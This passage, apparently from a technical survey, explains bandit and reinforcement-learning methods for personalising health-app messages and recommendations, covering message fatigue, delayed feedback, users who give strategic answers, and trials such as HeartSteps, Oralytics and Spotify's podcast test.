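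Suppose b = −0.4, c = 0.6 and μ = −0.5. A patient with engagement 0 complies 38% of the time, so the average effect of a recommendation on the next day's engagement is −0.4 + 0.6 × 0.38 = −0.17. At engagement 2, the patient complies 82% of the time and the average effect is +0.09. A model that only counts recent messages would not capture that the same recommendation, on average, raises engagement when it is already high and lowers it when it is low.

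The algorithm, UCB-BOLD, works in four steps:

1. Estimate a, b and c by regressing each day's engagement on the previous day's engagement, recommendation and response. Estimate μ by a logistic regression of compliance.
2. Add a bonus to the reward of each recommendation, larger where these estimates are less certain.
3. Work out the best recommendation for every level of engagement, counting later rewards discounted by γ per day.
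4. Follow this policy until the data have grown by a set factor, then return to step 1.

The reward is a known value for each completed treatment, minus an optional penalty for low engagement. The algorithm responds to the patient every day, unlike Block-OFUL. If engagement drops, it can recommend an easier treatment or none.

Regret is the sum of J*(xₜ) − J^π(xₜ) over all rounds, where J* is the highest expected discounted reward achievable from the patient's current state and J^π is the expected discounted reward of the learner's current policy from that state. Both values include later rewards, so a policy that recommends too much has high regret even if every recommendation looks best that day. But both start from the state that the learner's past actions produced, so regret doesn't count engagement the patient has already lost.

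With M treatments, expected regret is of order M^(3/2)√T/(1 − γ)³, ignoring logarithms. The factor 1/(1 − γ)³ grows as the future matters more, from 125 at γ = 0.8 to 8,000 at γ = 0.95.

### Tests on simulated patients

Pulick and colleagues tested UCB-BOLD on 100 patients simulated using data from a workplace trial. The trial sent 16 people a prompt to stand, a prompt to move or no message, chosen at random each hour, for up to four working weeks. The fitted model suggested that prompts, especially those to move, reduced engagement, while complying with them raised it. These estimates were quite uncertain because the trial had so few participants.

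The researchers then simulated two years of daily recommendations, with 25 runs per patient. They added an invented third treatment, a motivating activity that earned no reward itself but could raise engagement. They varied its strength and the relative value of the other two treatments, which gave 16 settings.

The table shows average regret among the patients each algorithm served worst, as a share of the regret from choosing at random. Each figure is the median across the settings. The myopic bandit sees the patient's engagement and learns how it affects compliance, but ignores how a recommendation affects later engagement. Q-learning plans ahead without a model of the patient. The table gives the better of two versions of Q-learning.

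| Algorithm | Worst half | Worst quarter | Worst tenth | Worst twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-BOLD | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Q-learning | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Myopic bandit | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Among these patients, the next best algorithm had 2.2 to 2.8 times the regret of UCB-BOLD. The pattern was similar when the simulation lasted only 180 days.

A myopic or fixed policy typically came close to the best possible result for 30% to 40% of patients, and in some settings for about half, because one treatment was the best choice for them at almost every level of engagement. When the motivating activity had no effect and one treatment was worth twice as much as the other, the myopic bandit had a lower median regret than UCB-BOLD. Planning mattered more when the motivating activity was strong, when low engagement carried a penalty or when later rewards counted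 for more.

These comparisons favour UCB-BOLD because the simulated patients follow its model exactly. Pulick and colleagues say they used the trial to generate plausible patients, not to test whether the model describes people better than the alternatives. The trial recorded no engagement scores, so they inferred engagement from compliance. They applied effects estimated from hourly prompts to daily recommendations, although tiredness may last for a different length of time when recommendations are daily.

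The daily check-in may be the model's weakest point in practice. The model requires an accurate answer every day, but patients who are losing interest are probably the most likely to skip the question, and being asked daily may itself tire them. If the app instead treats engagement as hidden, it has to infer engagement from whether patients comply, and UCB-BOLD's estimates and regret bound don't cover that case.

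Neither Hwang and colleagues nor Pulick and colleagues report a live trial, so the share of real patients who would benefit from planning is unknown. That share depends on how long the effects of a recommendation last.

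## Delayed feedback: what it repairs and what it does not

A recommendation can affect someone for days, and feedback on whether it worked can take days to arrive. Researchers call both of these "delay", but they are different problems.

Suppose the walking app sends a message at noon and the person goes for a walk, but their wristband uploads the steps only at night. The late upload delays the reward but does not change it. Now suppose the noon message makes the person less likely to respond to the next message, at four o'clock. This can happen even if the app receives every reward immediately. Gazi and colleagues draw this carry-over in their causal diagrams as an arrow from an action to the next state, and a slow upload does not add such an arrow.

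### Queues for late rewards

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed how to adapt an ordinary bandit algorithm to late rewards. Their method keeps a queue of unused rewards for each action:

1. Ask the ordinary algorithm which action it would take.
2. If that action's queue contains a reward, pass it to the algorithm, let it update and ask again.
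3. If the queue is empty, take the action for real, and keep taking it until one of its rewards arrives.
4. Put each new reward in the queue of the action that earned it.

The ordinary algorithm then runs as if there were no delay. This works because the rewards for an action are independent draws from one distribution, so the algorithm can use Monday's reward for a message in place of Friday's.

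The expected regret is at most the ordinary algorithm's regret plus

Σₐ Δₐ Gₐ,

where Δₐ is how far action a's average reward falls below the best action's, and Gₐ is the expected maximum number of its rewards outstanding at once. If messages are worse than silence by 0.05 and rewards take a day (five rounds) to arrive, the delay adds at most 0.25 units of regret. A two-week delay adds at most 3.5. These amounts don't grow with the length of the study.

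Delay increases regret more when rewards can change arbitrarily over time. For this case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm and give each decision to a copy that isn't waiting for a reward. With five rewards outstanding, six copies share the rounds. If one copy alone has regret √T over T rounds, six copies each handling T/6 rounds have total regret 6√(T/6), or about 2.4√T. Over 900 rounds, regret rises from 30 to 73. They did not prove that this increase is unavoidable for bandits.

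### Sales that may never happen

The queue method assumes that every action eventually produces a result, even if the result is zero. An online shop records sales, but customers don't report deciding not to buy. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) cites data from the advertising company Criteo in which only 35% of conversions (such as purchases) came within an hour, and about 13% came from advertisements shown more than two weeks earlier. A learner that counted only the results it had received would see only successes, so every advertisement would appear to work 100% of the time.

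One solution is to count each showing of an advertisement in proportion to the chance that any sale it led to would have arrived by now. Suppose a shop showed a new advertisement 60 times a week ago and 40 times today, and has made 6 sales. If 80% of sales arrive within a week and 35% on the first day, the corrected count is 60 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.35 = 62 showings. The estimated success rate is then 6/62, or 9.7%, instead of 6%. This moves the new advertisement ahead of an older one that made 8 sales from 100 showings months ago.

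This calculation requires the distribution of delays, which the 2017 paper takes as known. *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues, 2018) removed that requirement and extended the approach to contextual problems. Its version of LinUCB counts every missing sale as zero and ignores any sale that arrives more than m rounds late. This multiplies every estimate by the same factor τ, the share of sales that arrive within m rounds. With τ = 0.8, success rates of 10% and 5% are estimated as 8% and 4%, which leaves their order unchanged. The algorithm also uses a larger confidence bonus, because results from the last m actions may not have arrived yet.

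For actions described by d numbers, regret is at most of order

(d√T + md)/τ,

ignoring logarithms. A longer cut-off misses fewer sales but increases the term md. If the average delay is known, a cut-off of twice that length catches at least half of the sales.

The order of the estimates is reliable only if all actions have the same distribution of delays. Suppose advertisement A succeeds 10% of the time, but only half of its sales arrive before the cut-off. B succeeds 7% of the time, and 90% of its sales arrive before the cut-off. The learner sees rates of 5% for A and 6.3% for B, so it prefers B, the worse advertisement. A health app could make the same mistake if it compared a message suggesting a walk now with one suggesting a walk tomorrow.

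### Rewards that arrive as one sum

Sometimes the learner can't tell which action earned a reward. A patient may improve after several treatments, for example, without anyone knowing which one worked. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that sees only the sum of the rewards arriving in each round.

Their algorithm, ODAF, plays each action for a long stretch, so that most of the rewards arriving during the stretch belong to that action. It then compares the actions' average rewards, drops any action that trails the best by more than a set margin, and halves the margin for the next phase. Between phases, it plays one of the remaining actions for a while and discards the rewards that arrive. Without this gap, late rewards from one phase could affect both which actions remain and how they score in the next phase.

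With K actions, the regret bounds are of the following order.

| What the learner sees | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| Each reward immediately | √(KT log T) |
| Late rewards, each matched to its action | √(KT log T) + K × average delay |
| Only the sum of late rewards | √(KT log K) + K × average delay |

The bound is therefore almost the same when the algorithm cannot tell which action produced which reward. But it needs to know the average delay and, for the bound in the last row, an upper limit on the delay.

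### A complete record can still favour the wrong action

In the earlier app example, the reward is 1.0 a round, plus 0.2 if the app sends a message in that round, minus 0.3 if it sent one in the previous round. Suppose every reward arrives five rounds late, labelled with the round it belongs to.

| Round | Action | Reward | Arrives in round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send | 1.2 | 6 |
| 2 | Send | 0.9 | 7 |
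| 3 | Stay silent | 0.7 | 8 |
| 4 | Stay silent | 1.0 | 9 |

By the end of round 9, the app has the same record of these rounds as it would have had without the delay. Sending has averaged 1.05 and silence 0.85, so the app then sends every time and, as before, loses about 90 units over 900 rounds. In an ordinary bandit problem where one action is worse by 0.2, a five-round delay would add at most 1 unit to regret.

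The app goes wrong because the message in round 2 lowers the reward in round 3, and that loss is recorded as a result of sending no message. Matching each reward to its own round, however accurately, does not correct this error.

Redefining the reward can correct it. Suppose the app credits each action with the rewards from its own round and the next, and chooses the next action at random. A message then gains 0.2 in its own round and loses 0.3 in the next, so it correctly scores 0.1 worse than silence. ODAF's long stretches would also favour silence, for the same reason that batching does, but its guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that an action's reward doesn't depend on earlier actions.

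Neither approach helps when the best plan alternates between options, because both give each action a single score.

### Early signals of a long-run reward

A reward that covers a longer period can include more of an action's later effects, but the learner has to wait longer for it. Spotify faced this tradeoff when it wanted to recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre et al., 2023) defines the reward as the number of days on which a listener returns to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it. The learner therefore waits two months for a new show's first complete reward.

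Their algorithm updates its estimate as each day's data arrive. It represents each listener by a list of 59 ones and zeros, one for each day, and assumes that

- a show's average list is a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ
- each listener's list equals the show's average plus noise with covariance V.

The matrix Σ records patterns across shows, such as whether a strong first week tends to precede strong later weeks. After the first ℓ days of a listener's list, the expected average for all 59 days becomes

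μ′ = μ + C(S + N)⁻¹(z − m).

Here z is what the listener did on those ℓ days and m is what the model predicted. S and N are the parts of Σ and V for those days, and C is the part of Σ that links them to all 59 days. This method, called a Bayesian filter, compares z with m and uses the difference to revise the forecast for the remaining days.

A simplified version uses only the first week's total. Suppose listeners to older shows returned on 1.0 day in the first week and 3.4 days overall. Across shows, the first-week averages have a variance of 0.09 and a covariance of 0.33 with the overall averages. The variance between listeners to the same show is 2.25 in the first week. If n listeners to a new show average 1.5 days in that week, the forecast for the whole period is

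3.4 + [0.33 / (0.09 + 2.25/n)] × (1.5 − 1.0).

The forecast is 3.9 days with ten listeners and 4.9 days with a hundred, because the strong first week is less likely to be due to chance in the larger group.

The filter also calculates how uncertain each forecast is, which Thompson sampling requires. McDonald and colleagues chose Thompson sampling partly because its random draws keep its choices varied until new data arrive, whereas a UCB algorithm makes the same choice until new data change its scores.

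### Podcast data and a live test

McDonald and colleagues used 8.77 million listening records. They estimated μ, Σ and V from 200 shows that first appeared in late 2021 and tested the method on 200 newer ones. Shows differed widely, with the middle half averaging between 2.6 and 4.6 return days. The researchers calculated that, with unlimited listeners, eight days of data would explain half of the variance in shows' long-run averages, and a month would explain 95%.

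In simulations of 180 days, the algorithm performed nearly as well as one that received all 59 days of feedback immediately. An algorithm that waited for complete rewards had no feedback to guide its choices for the first two months. Another used only whether people returned the day after discovering a show. It did about as well for roughly a month, but then settled on a few shows that were not the best.

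In an extended version of *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) report a two-month live test with hundreds of millions of users on a Spotify shelf of podcasts that were new to each user. Both versions of the shelf ranked a show by the chance that the user would try it, multiplied by the expected number of days they would then listen. The existing version estimated those days only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a fixed default. The other version estimated the days with the filter.

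The table shows the filter's effect on listening that began on the shelf, per recommendation shown.

| Measure | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Users trying a show | Nearly 30% more | Slightly fewer |
| Days of listening over 60 days | Over 50% more | 7% more |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | Over 50% more | Over 10% more |

Spotify later used the method to recommend podcasts to all its users. The test is strong evidence that early signals improved the ranking. It did not test the bandit's exploration, because the live version always ranked shows by their best current estimates and never tried an uncertain one just to learn about it. The measures leave out listening that began elsewhere, so some of the gain may have replaced other listening.

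Zhang and colleagues assume that a different group of users arrives each day, and that a user's listening depends only on the show the system recommended to them. These assumptions rule out carry-over between recommendations. They are fairly mild for a shelf that shows only unfamiliar podcasts, though people could still tire of a genre or start ignoring the shelf.

### When an early signal misleads

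An early signal can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Someone may try a podcast because of its title and never return, or follow a weekly show regularly without listening the day after discovering it. In the live test, the filter produced slightly fewer first listens across all shows but more listening over 60 days, so a company that judged it by first listens would have rejected it.

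The algorithm also relies on data from earlier shows to estimate how early behaviour relates to later behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the estimated averages and covariances with uninformative ones that treated the days as unrelated, the algorithm did about as badly as one that waited for complete rewards. Estimates from earlier shows could mislead it if a new kind of show attracts listeners in a different way.

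Carry-over can change how early responses relate to later ones. A filter trained on HeartSteps could learn to predict that the effect of walking suggestions will fade, but that trial kept the probability of sending a suggestion constant. If a new app sends more messages after a promising first week, people may tire of them sooner than they did in the trial, which would make the filter's forecasts too high. Correcting the forecasts requires data on how people respond to different message schedules.

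### People who answer to steer the learner

People can also change their answers to influence what the learner does next. Suppose a reader would truthfully rate political cartoons 8 out of 9 and family strips 6, and knows the app shows more of whatever scores well. The reader gets more political cartoons by rating family strips 1 instead.

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, analyse this incentive in online advertising, where the same buyer may buy thousands of slots a day. In each round, the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. The seller doesn't know what a slot is worth to the buyer and tries to learn it from the answers. Amin and colleagues cite evidence from search advertising that buyers act strategically and that this reduces sellers' revenue.

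Suppose a slot is worth 0.80 to the buyer, who refuses every price above 0.10. An ordinary bandit algorithm learns that higher prices earn nothing and settles near 0.10. Its regret is low because 0.10 is the best fixed price against those refusals, even though an honest buyer would have paid up to 0.80.

Policy regret doesn't measure the loss either. This buyer follows the same rule whatever the seller did before, so a different history would not change the buyer's responses. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

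Whether the buyer gains by lying depends on how much the buyer values the future. Let γ be the value of a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now. One of the paper's algorithms starts with a high price and lowers it slightly after each refusal, by about 3% for a 900-round problem. If the price is 0.70, a buyer who values the item at 0.80 gains 0.10 by accepting. Refusing gives up that gain but lowers later prices to about 0.68, which raises the gain in each later round to about 0.12.

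If we ignore the end of the study, always accepting is worth 0.10/(1 − γ), and refusing once is worth about 0.123γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.8, accepting is worth 0.50 and refusing 0.49, so the buyer accepts. With γ = 0.95, accepting is worth 2.0 and refusing 2.3, so the buyer refuses.

For a buyer with a fixed value, this algorithm has strategic regret of order √T/(1 − γ). Amin and colleagues also prove that no seller can avoid linear strategic regret against a buyer who values all rounds equally.

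### Reacting slowly on purpose

Lowering the price in small steps limits what a buyer can gain from one refusal. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) develop a more general remedy, in which the learner waits before using an answer. In a Stackelberg game, one side moves first and the other responds, as when a seller sets a price.

Suppose each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the person, and an answer can't affect the learner's choices for D rounds. The most the person can gain from a false answer, valued today, is

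γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ/(1 − γ).

With a long enough delay, this gain falls below any chosen amount ε, and the person has no reason to sacrifice more than ε now. If ε is 0.1, a buyer won't refuse a price of 0.60 for something worth 0.80, because that would sacrifice 0.20. The seller can therefore infer from a refusal at 0.60 that the item is worth at most 0.70 to the buyer. The learning algorithm still has to tolerate errors of up to ε in the answers.

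The delay needed is about

D = [1/(1 − γ)] × log(1 / [(1 − γ)ε]).

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the delay is 47 rounds, or about nine days of the walking app. For γ = 0.99, it is 691 rounds, which would leave little of a 900-round study for using the answers. Long-term users may well value the future this much. Haghtalab and colleagues note that γ can also represent uncertainty about whether the person will still be taking part next round. People who expect to leave soon have less reason to steer the learner.

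A simple way to create the delay is to run D copies of the algorithm in turn, but this can multiply regret by up to D. Learning in batches often adds less regret. For pricing, Haghtalab and colleagues obtain strategic regret of order √T + 1/(1 − γ), ignoring logarithms, so the buyer's patience adds to regret instead of multiplying it. This bound holds only when γ is known; otherwise, their method's regret is again multiplied by a factor that depends on the buyer's patience.

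The argument also requires that people lose something now by answering falsely. A buyer who refuses a good price loses the purchase, and someone who skips a walk to influence the app loses the walk. The comics reader loses nothing by giving a family strip a 1, so even a tiny later benefit makes the false score worthwhile. Delay then removes the incentive only if the score comes too late to affect anything the reader cares about. The same problem arises when someone rates a chatbot's answers to influence its future behavior, since a dishonest rating takes no more effort than an honest one.

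Slow updating also handles fatigue poorly. If a person tires of messages on Monday, an app with a 47-round delay won't respond until the middle of the following week. By then it may have sent dozens more messages. Its model omits the harm those messages do, because it assumes that the person gives honest feedback and doesn't change.

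## Health apps that charge each message for its future burden

A health app can account for message fatigue before it appears by subtracting a message's estimated later harm from its immediate benefit. Two research teams have built this into contextual bandits and run them in trials that followed the same people for months. A third trial uses a learner that plans ahead instead of a bandit.

| Trial | Aim | Decisions per person | How it counts future burden |
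|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps V2 | More walking | 450 in 90 days | A cost calculated from recent messages |
| Oralytics | Better toothbrushing | 140 in 70 days | A penalty that researchers set by hand |
| ADAPT | More enjoyment of exercise | About 430 in 36 weeks | A planner that estimates long-run value |

### How HeartSteps V2 prices a suggestion

HeartSteps V2 was for people with mildly high blood pressure. As in V1, the app decided five times a day whether to suggest a walk. The reward was the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The app made no suggestion when one would be unsafe, for example if the person seemed to be driving.

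Liao and colleagues summarise recent messages in a single number, the dosage X, which starts at zero. After a message,

X(t+1) = 0.95X(t) + 1,

and otherwise X(t+1) = 0.95X(t). Messages about sitting less, which the app sends separately, also count. If the person got a message before every decision, the dosage would approach 20. Once the messages stop, it halves in 13 or 14 decisions, or just under three days.

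The algorithm uses dosage to build a small Markov decision process. In this model, a message affects later rewards only by raising the dosage. Everything else, such as location and temperature, is drawn afresh each round from the person's past data. That is unrealistic, since a cold morning usually comes before a cold afternoon, but it means the algorithm doesn't need to learn how one context leads to the next.

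Let H(x, a) be the highest total of discounted later rewards after action a at dosage x, where a is 1 for a suggestion and 0 for silence. In context s, a suggestion is worth sending if

r(s, 1) + γH(x, 1) > r(s, 0) + γH(x, 0).

Rearranging gives

r(s, 1) − r(s, 0) > γ[H(x, 0) − H(x, 1)] = η(x).

The left side is the immediate benefit, and η(x) is the future cost. Each night, the app updates both:

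1. It re-estimates the immediate benefit as a weighted sum of features, including dosage, location and recent use of the app.
2. It solves the small decision process with the person's data so far, which gives a new H.
3. It averages this H with one calculated from V1 data, and computes η(x) for the next day.

During the day, the app works like a Thompson sampler, except that a benefit drawn at random from its current estimate has to exceed η(x) instead of zero. The app calculates the probability of this and clips it, raising any value below 0.1 to 0.1 and lowering any value above 0.8 to 0.8. It then sends a suggestion with the clipped probability.

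### One decision in numbers

If a person's dosage is 8, a suggestion would bring it to 0.95 × 8 + 1 = 8.6 by the next decision. Without the suggestion, there is an 80% chance that it falls to 7.6 and a 20% chance that a message about sitting less brings it to 8.6 anyway. The suggestion therefore adds 0.8 units on average.

Suppose also that each unit of dosage lowers the logarithm of the step count by 0.01, or about 1% of steps, at every later decision. The extra dosage fades by 5% a round. With γ = 0.9, each later round also counts 10% less than the one before. The future cost is then

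η = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.05.

If the estimated immediate benefit is 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.06, a random draw exceeds zero 91% of the time. A plain Thompson sampler with the same limits would therefore send with the maximum probability, 0.8. HeartSteps V2 compares the draw with η, which is 0.05 here, and so sends with probability 0.69. If each unit of dosage lowered the reward by 0.03 instead of 0.01, η would be 0.15 and the probability would drop to 0.12.

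This example ignores the fact that suggestions have a weaker effect at high dosage. The app's calculation includes this, which makes η depend on x. Without discounting, the later losses would total 0.16, twice the benefit, and sending nothing would be the better choice. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the app counts less than a third of that loss.

With these limits on the probability, a person who is available at all five decision times gets an average of 0.5 to 4 suggestions a day. The limits also keep the app learning about both actions, let researchers analyse the data after the trial, and make it possible to estimate the immediate benefit without knowing why some days are more active than others.

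### Action-centring

Like RoME, HeartSteps V2 doesn't need a correct model of the baseline, which is how much people would walk without a suggestion. Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017), in *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, showed how to cancel the baseline out of the estimate. Let A be 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if it doesn't, and let π be the probability with which it sends one. Multiply each reward by A − π. Given the person's situation and history, the average of this product is

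π(1 − π) r(1) − (1 − π)π r(0) = π(1 − π)[r(1) − r(0)].

The first term comes from rounds with a suggestion, which happen with probability π and have A − π = 1 − π. The second comes from rounds without one, which happen with probability 1 − π and have A − π = −π. Anything that raises both rewards equally cancels out.

Suppose the baseline is 4.0 on dry days and 2.0 on wet days, a suggestion adds 0.2, and π is 0.5. On a dry day, the product is 0.5 × 4.2 = 2.1 after a suggestion and −0.5 × 4.0 = −2.0 after silence. These average 0.05. On a wet day, the products are 1.1 and −1.0, which also average 0.05. Dividing by π(1 − π) = 0.25 gives the correct effect of 0.2 in both cases. If π were 0 or 1, π(1 − π) would be zero and the app could not estimate the effect.

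Single rounds give very noisy estimates, here 8.4 or −8.0 on a dry day. HeartSteps V2 reduces the noise by also fitting a rough model of the baseline:

reward = gᵀα₀ + π fᵀα₁ + (A − π) fᵀβ + noise.

The features in g predict the baseline, the second term allows for changes in the sending probability, and fᵀβ is the effect of a suggestion. If the model of the effect is right, the estimate of β is unbiased even when the baseline model is wrong.

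Greenewald and colleagues proved regret of order d²√T, where d is the number of features that describe the effect. This bound holds even if the baseline is arbitrarily complicated and changes over time, conditions under which ordinary Thompson sampling can have linear regret. They also replayed V1 data through both algorithms. Compared with V1's fixed sending probability, the action-centred version raised steps by an estimated 3.9% and the ordinary one by 1.6%. As with any replay, these estimates can't capture any benefit from avoiding fatigue.

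Action-centring doesn't solve the problem of future burden either. In the earlier example of a message that adds 0.2 now and takes away 0.3 in the next round, the loss is part of the next round's baseline, so it cancels. The bandit needs η(x) to account for that loss.

### Testing HeartSteps V2

Liao and colleagues compared their algorithm with a plain Thompson sampler in a simulator built from the data of the 37 V1 participants. They divided the participants into three groups, chose the settings on two groups and tested on the third, then rotated the groups. The plain sampler used the same features, including dosage, and had the same limits on its probabilities.

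The new algorithm earned more total reward for 29 of the 37 simulated people. The average gain was 29.8 over 450 decisions, or about 0.066 per decision, which corresponds to roughly 7% more steps per half hour. Both action-centring and the penalty for future burden could have contributed. The researchers tried six values of γ, including zero, which removes the penalty, and 0.9 worked best in all three rotations. This is some evidence that the penalty mattered. But the simulated people responded to dosage exactly as the algorithm's model assumes, so real users might benefit less.

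The pilot had no plain Thompson sampler for comparison. Liao and colleagues compared eight participants' steps after each decision time with their steps in a first week without suggestions. Seven of the eight walked more, and the average increase was 125 steps per half hour. Other features of the app could have contributed to the increase, and people may walk more when they first get an activity app.

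Data from two participants showed weaknesses in the algorithm. One didn't respond to suggestions, and the app kept sending them with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 even after the estimated benefit fell below zero. The other responded well until about 10 July, when the effect began to fade after many suggestions, but the sending probability didn't start to drop until about 16 July. The penalty for future burden had lowered the probability by less than the researchers wanted, and they began revising the algorithm.

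*Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) later covered a different part of the app, the messages that interrupt long periods of sitting. The algorithm for these messages limits burden with a quota of 1.5 a day on average, spread evenly over the times when the person is sedentary. In data from 82 participants in V2 and the longer V3 trial, it met both targets on average but not for every individual. This is evidence that a quota can work in practice, but it doesn't show whether the learned cost on walking suggestions worked.

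### Oralytics sets the penalty by hand

Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease. An hour before their usual morning and evening brushing times, it decides whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on their brushing. A toothbrush with sensors measures brushing quality Q, the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, capped at 180.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, proposed training the bandit on Q − C instead of Q. The cost C is zero when the app stays silent. When it sends a prompt, C is the sum of two penalties:

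- 100 if the person has recently brushed well (an average above 111) and received prompts at more than about 50% of decisions
- 100 if the person has recently received prompts at more than about 80% of decisions, however well they brush.

Both averages cover the past week and give more weight to recent days. The team set a lower threshold for good brushers because it believed unnecessary prompts annoy them sooner.

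Suppose someone has averaged 115 seconds of brushing and received prompts at 60% of recent decisions. If they brush for 120 seconds after another prompt, the bandit subtracts a penalty of 100 and records a reward of 20. If they brush for 110 seconds without a prompt, it records 110. The bandit therefore learns to avoid prompts in this situation, although the prompt added ten seconds of brushing. If they had received prompts at 85% of recent decisions, a second penalty of 100 would apply, and the same 120 seconds would count as −80.

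A full decision process would replace C with the difference between the future value of staying silent and that of sending a prompt. Trella and colleagues call their C a crude proxy for that difference. They kept a bandit because they expected the data to be too scarce and noisy to learn how prompts change a person's state. They also needed software that would run reliably without supervision, because researchers can't easily change an algorithm once a clinical trial has started.

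The researchers tested the penalties in a simulator based on 13 people's brushing. None of these people had received prompts, so the researchers had to invent the prompts' effects. They tried three strengths of habituation and compared results for the average user and the worst-off quarter. The bandit with no penalty did worst in all six comparisons, even though it was judged on actual brushing. However, the simulated users became less responsive at exactly the thresholds that triggered the penalties, so the test shows that a penalty helps when its designers have correctly guessed where fatigue begins.

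### What the Oralytics trial found

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on the main trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. The trial enrolled 79 people for 70 days each, and 72 of them had usable data. The bandit pooled everyone's data in one model and updated it every Sunday.

The trial also showed why the team wanted a simple system. The service that made the decisions went down in November, affecting 23 people, and again in January, affecting 24. Their phones kept following the last schedule they had received, because each app update downloaded decisions for the rest of the trial. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes a further safeguard against burden, in which staff checked every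 day whether anyone was getting too many or too few prompts.

After the trial, the researchers asked whether the bandit had learned anything or had just picked up chance patterns. They built a simulator from the participants' data and removed any benefit of prompts in one situation. They simulated the whole trial 500 times to see how often the bandit would still appear to have learned something there. They did this for 16 situations and highlighted three.

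| Time | Recent brushing | Recent prompts | Opened app the day before | What the bandit seemed to learn | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | Prompts help | Unlikely |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | Prompts don't help | Unlikely |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | Prompts help | Yes |

The estimated benefit for the situation in the last row rose over the course of the trial. This rise may not reflect learning, because similar rises were common in simulated trials where prompts had no effect.

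The analysis provides little evidence about the penalties' effect. In the trial data, the rate of recent prompts was at or below 45% for three quarters of decisions. If the trial kept the planned thresholds of 50% and 80%, most decisions carried no penalty. The penalties may have kept this rate low, or the bandit may have sent few prompts for other reasons. Everyone used the same algorithm, so the re-sampling also can't show whether people brushed better than they would have under a different one. The team planned a second phase, a randomized controlled trial, to start in spring 2025.

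### Why a rough charge can beat a better model

A hand-set penalty is almost certainly wrong for any given person, but it can still be more accurate than one estimated from that person's own data, because a message's later effects are hard to measure.

Suppose a message lowers the total reward over the next ten decisions by 0.10, and the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1. An app sends messages at random half the time for 450 decisions. Its estimate of a message's immediate effect has a standard error of 2/√450, or 0.09. To estimate the later reduction without further assumptions, the app has to compare sums of ten rewards. The noise in these sums is √10 times as large, so the standard error is 0.30, three times the reduction.

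A designer who guessed a future burden of 0.05 would be wrong by only 0.05. The app's own estimate would need 16,000 decisions, or nearly nine years at five a day, to reach a standard error that small. With 450 decisions, the estimate's variance (error due to chance) adds more error than the guess's bias (error that more data won't remove).

HeartSteps V2 compromises between bias and variance. Its dosage model replaces ten separate later effects with one number that fades at a fixed rate, and its starting values come from V1 participants. The discount factor involves the same tradeoff, because values near 1 count more of the future harm but make estimates noisier. This may be why 0.9 did better than 0.95 in the simulator.

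An approximate penalty for future burden performs worst when it has the wrong sign. The data behind UCB-BOLD suggested that complying with prompts raises engagement. If so, a message now might make later messages work better for someone who usually complies. The Oralytics penalty can never be negative, so it would discourage messages that help such a person form a habit.

### Randomized trials of personalised messages

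To find out whether learning improves people's behaviour or health, researchers must compare a group whose messages a learner chooses with a group that gets something else. The conclusions they can draw depend on what the second group gets.

*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports on DIAMANTE, a trial of text messages that encourage physical activity. A secondary analysis, *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention on Improving Patient-Provider Health Care*, describes its three groups. For six months, one group received only weekly messages asking about their mood. The other two also received two texts a day, chosen at random for one group and by a reinforcement learning algorithm for the other. Comparing these two groups isolates the value of learning, while comparing either with the first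 includes the effect of receiving daily texts.

Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) studied whether messages personalised by an algorithm affected how reliably people with type 2 diabetes took their medicine. They reported the study, called REINFORCE, in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*.

StayWell, a 60-day texting programme for mental health, shows why the comparison group matters. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,121 adults to texts chosen by a learner, texts chosen at random or messages that only monitored their mood. Across the groups, depression symptoms fell by 25% and anxiety symptoms by 24%, but there was no significant difference in depression between the groups. If the researchers had followed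 only the people who received personalised texts, as in the HeartSteps pilot, they might have credited the algorithm with the improvement.

In PEARL, a large trial of an exercise assistant, the learner produced a modest short-term gain in steps, but its effect on the primary outcome at two months was not statistically significant (*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*). A group whose messages followed fixed rules, based on a questionnaire at the start, showed no significant advantage either.

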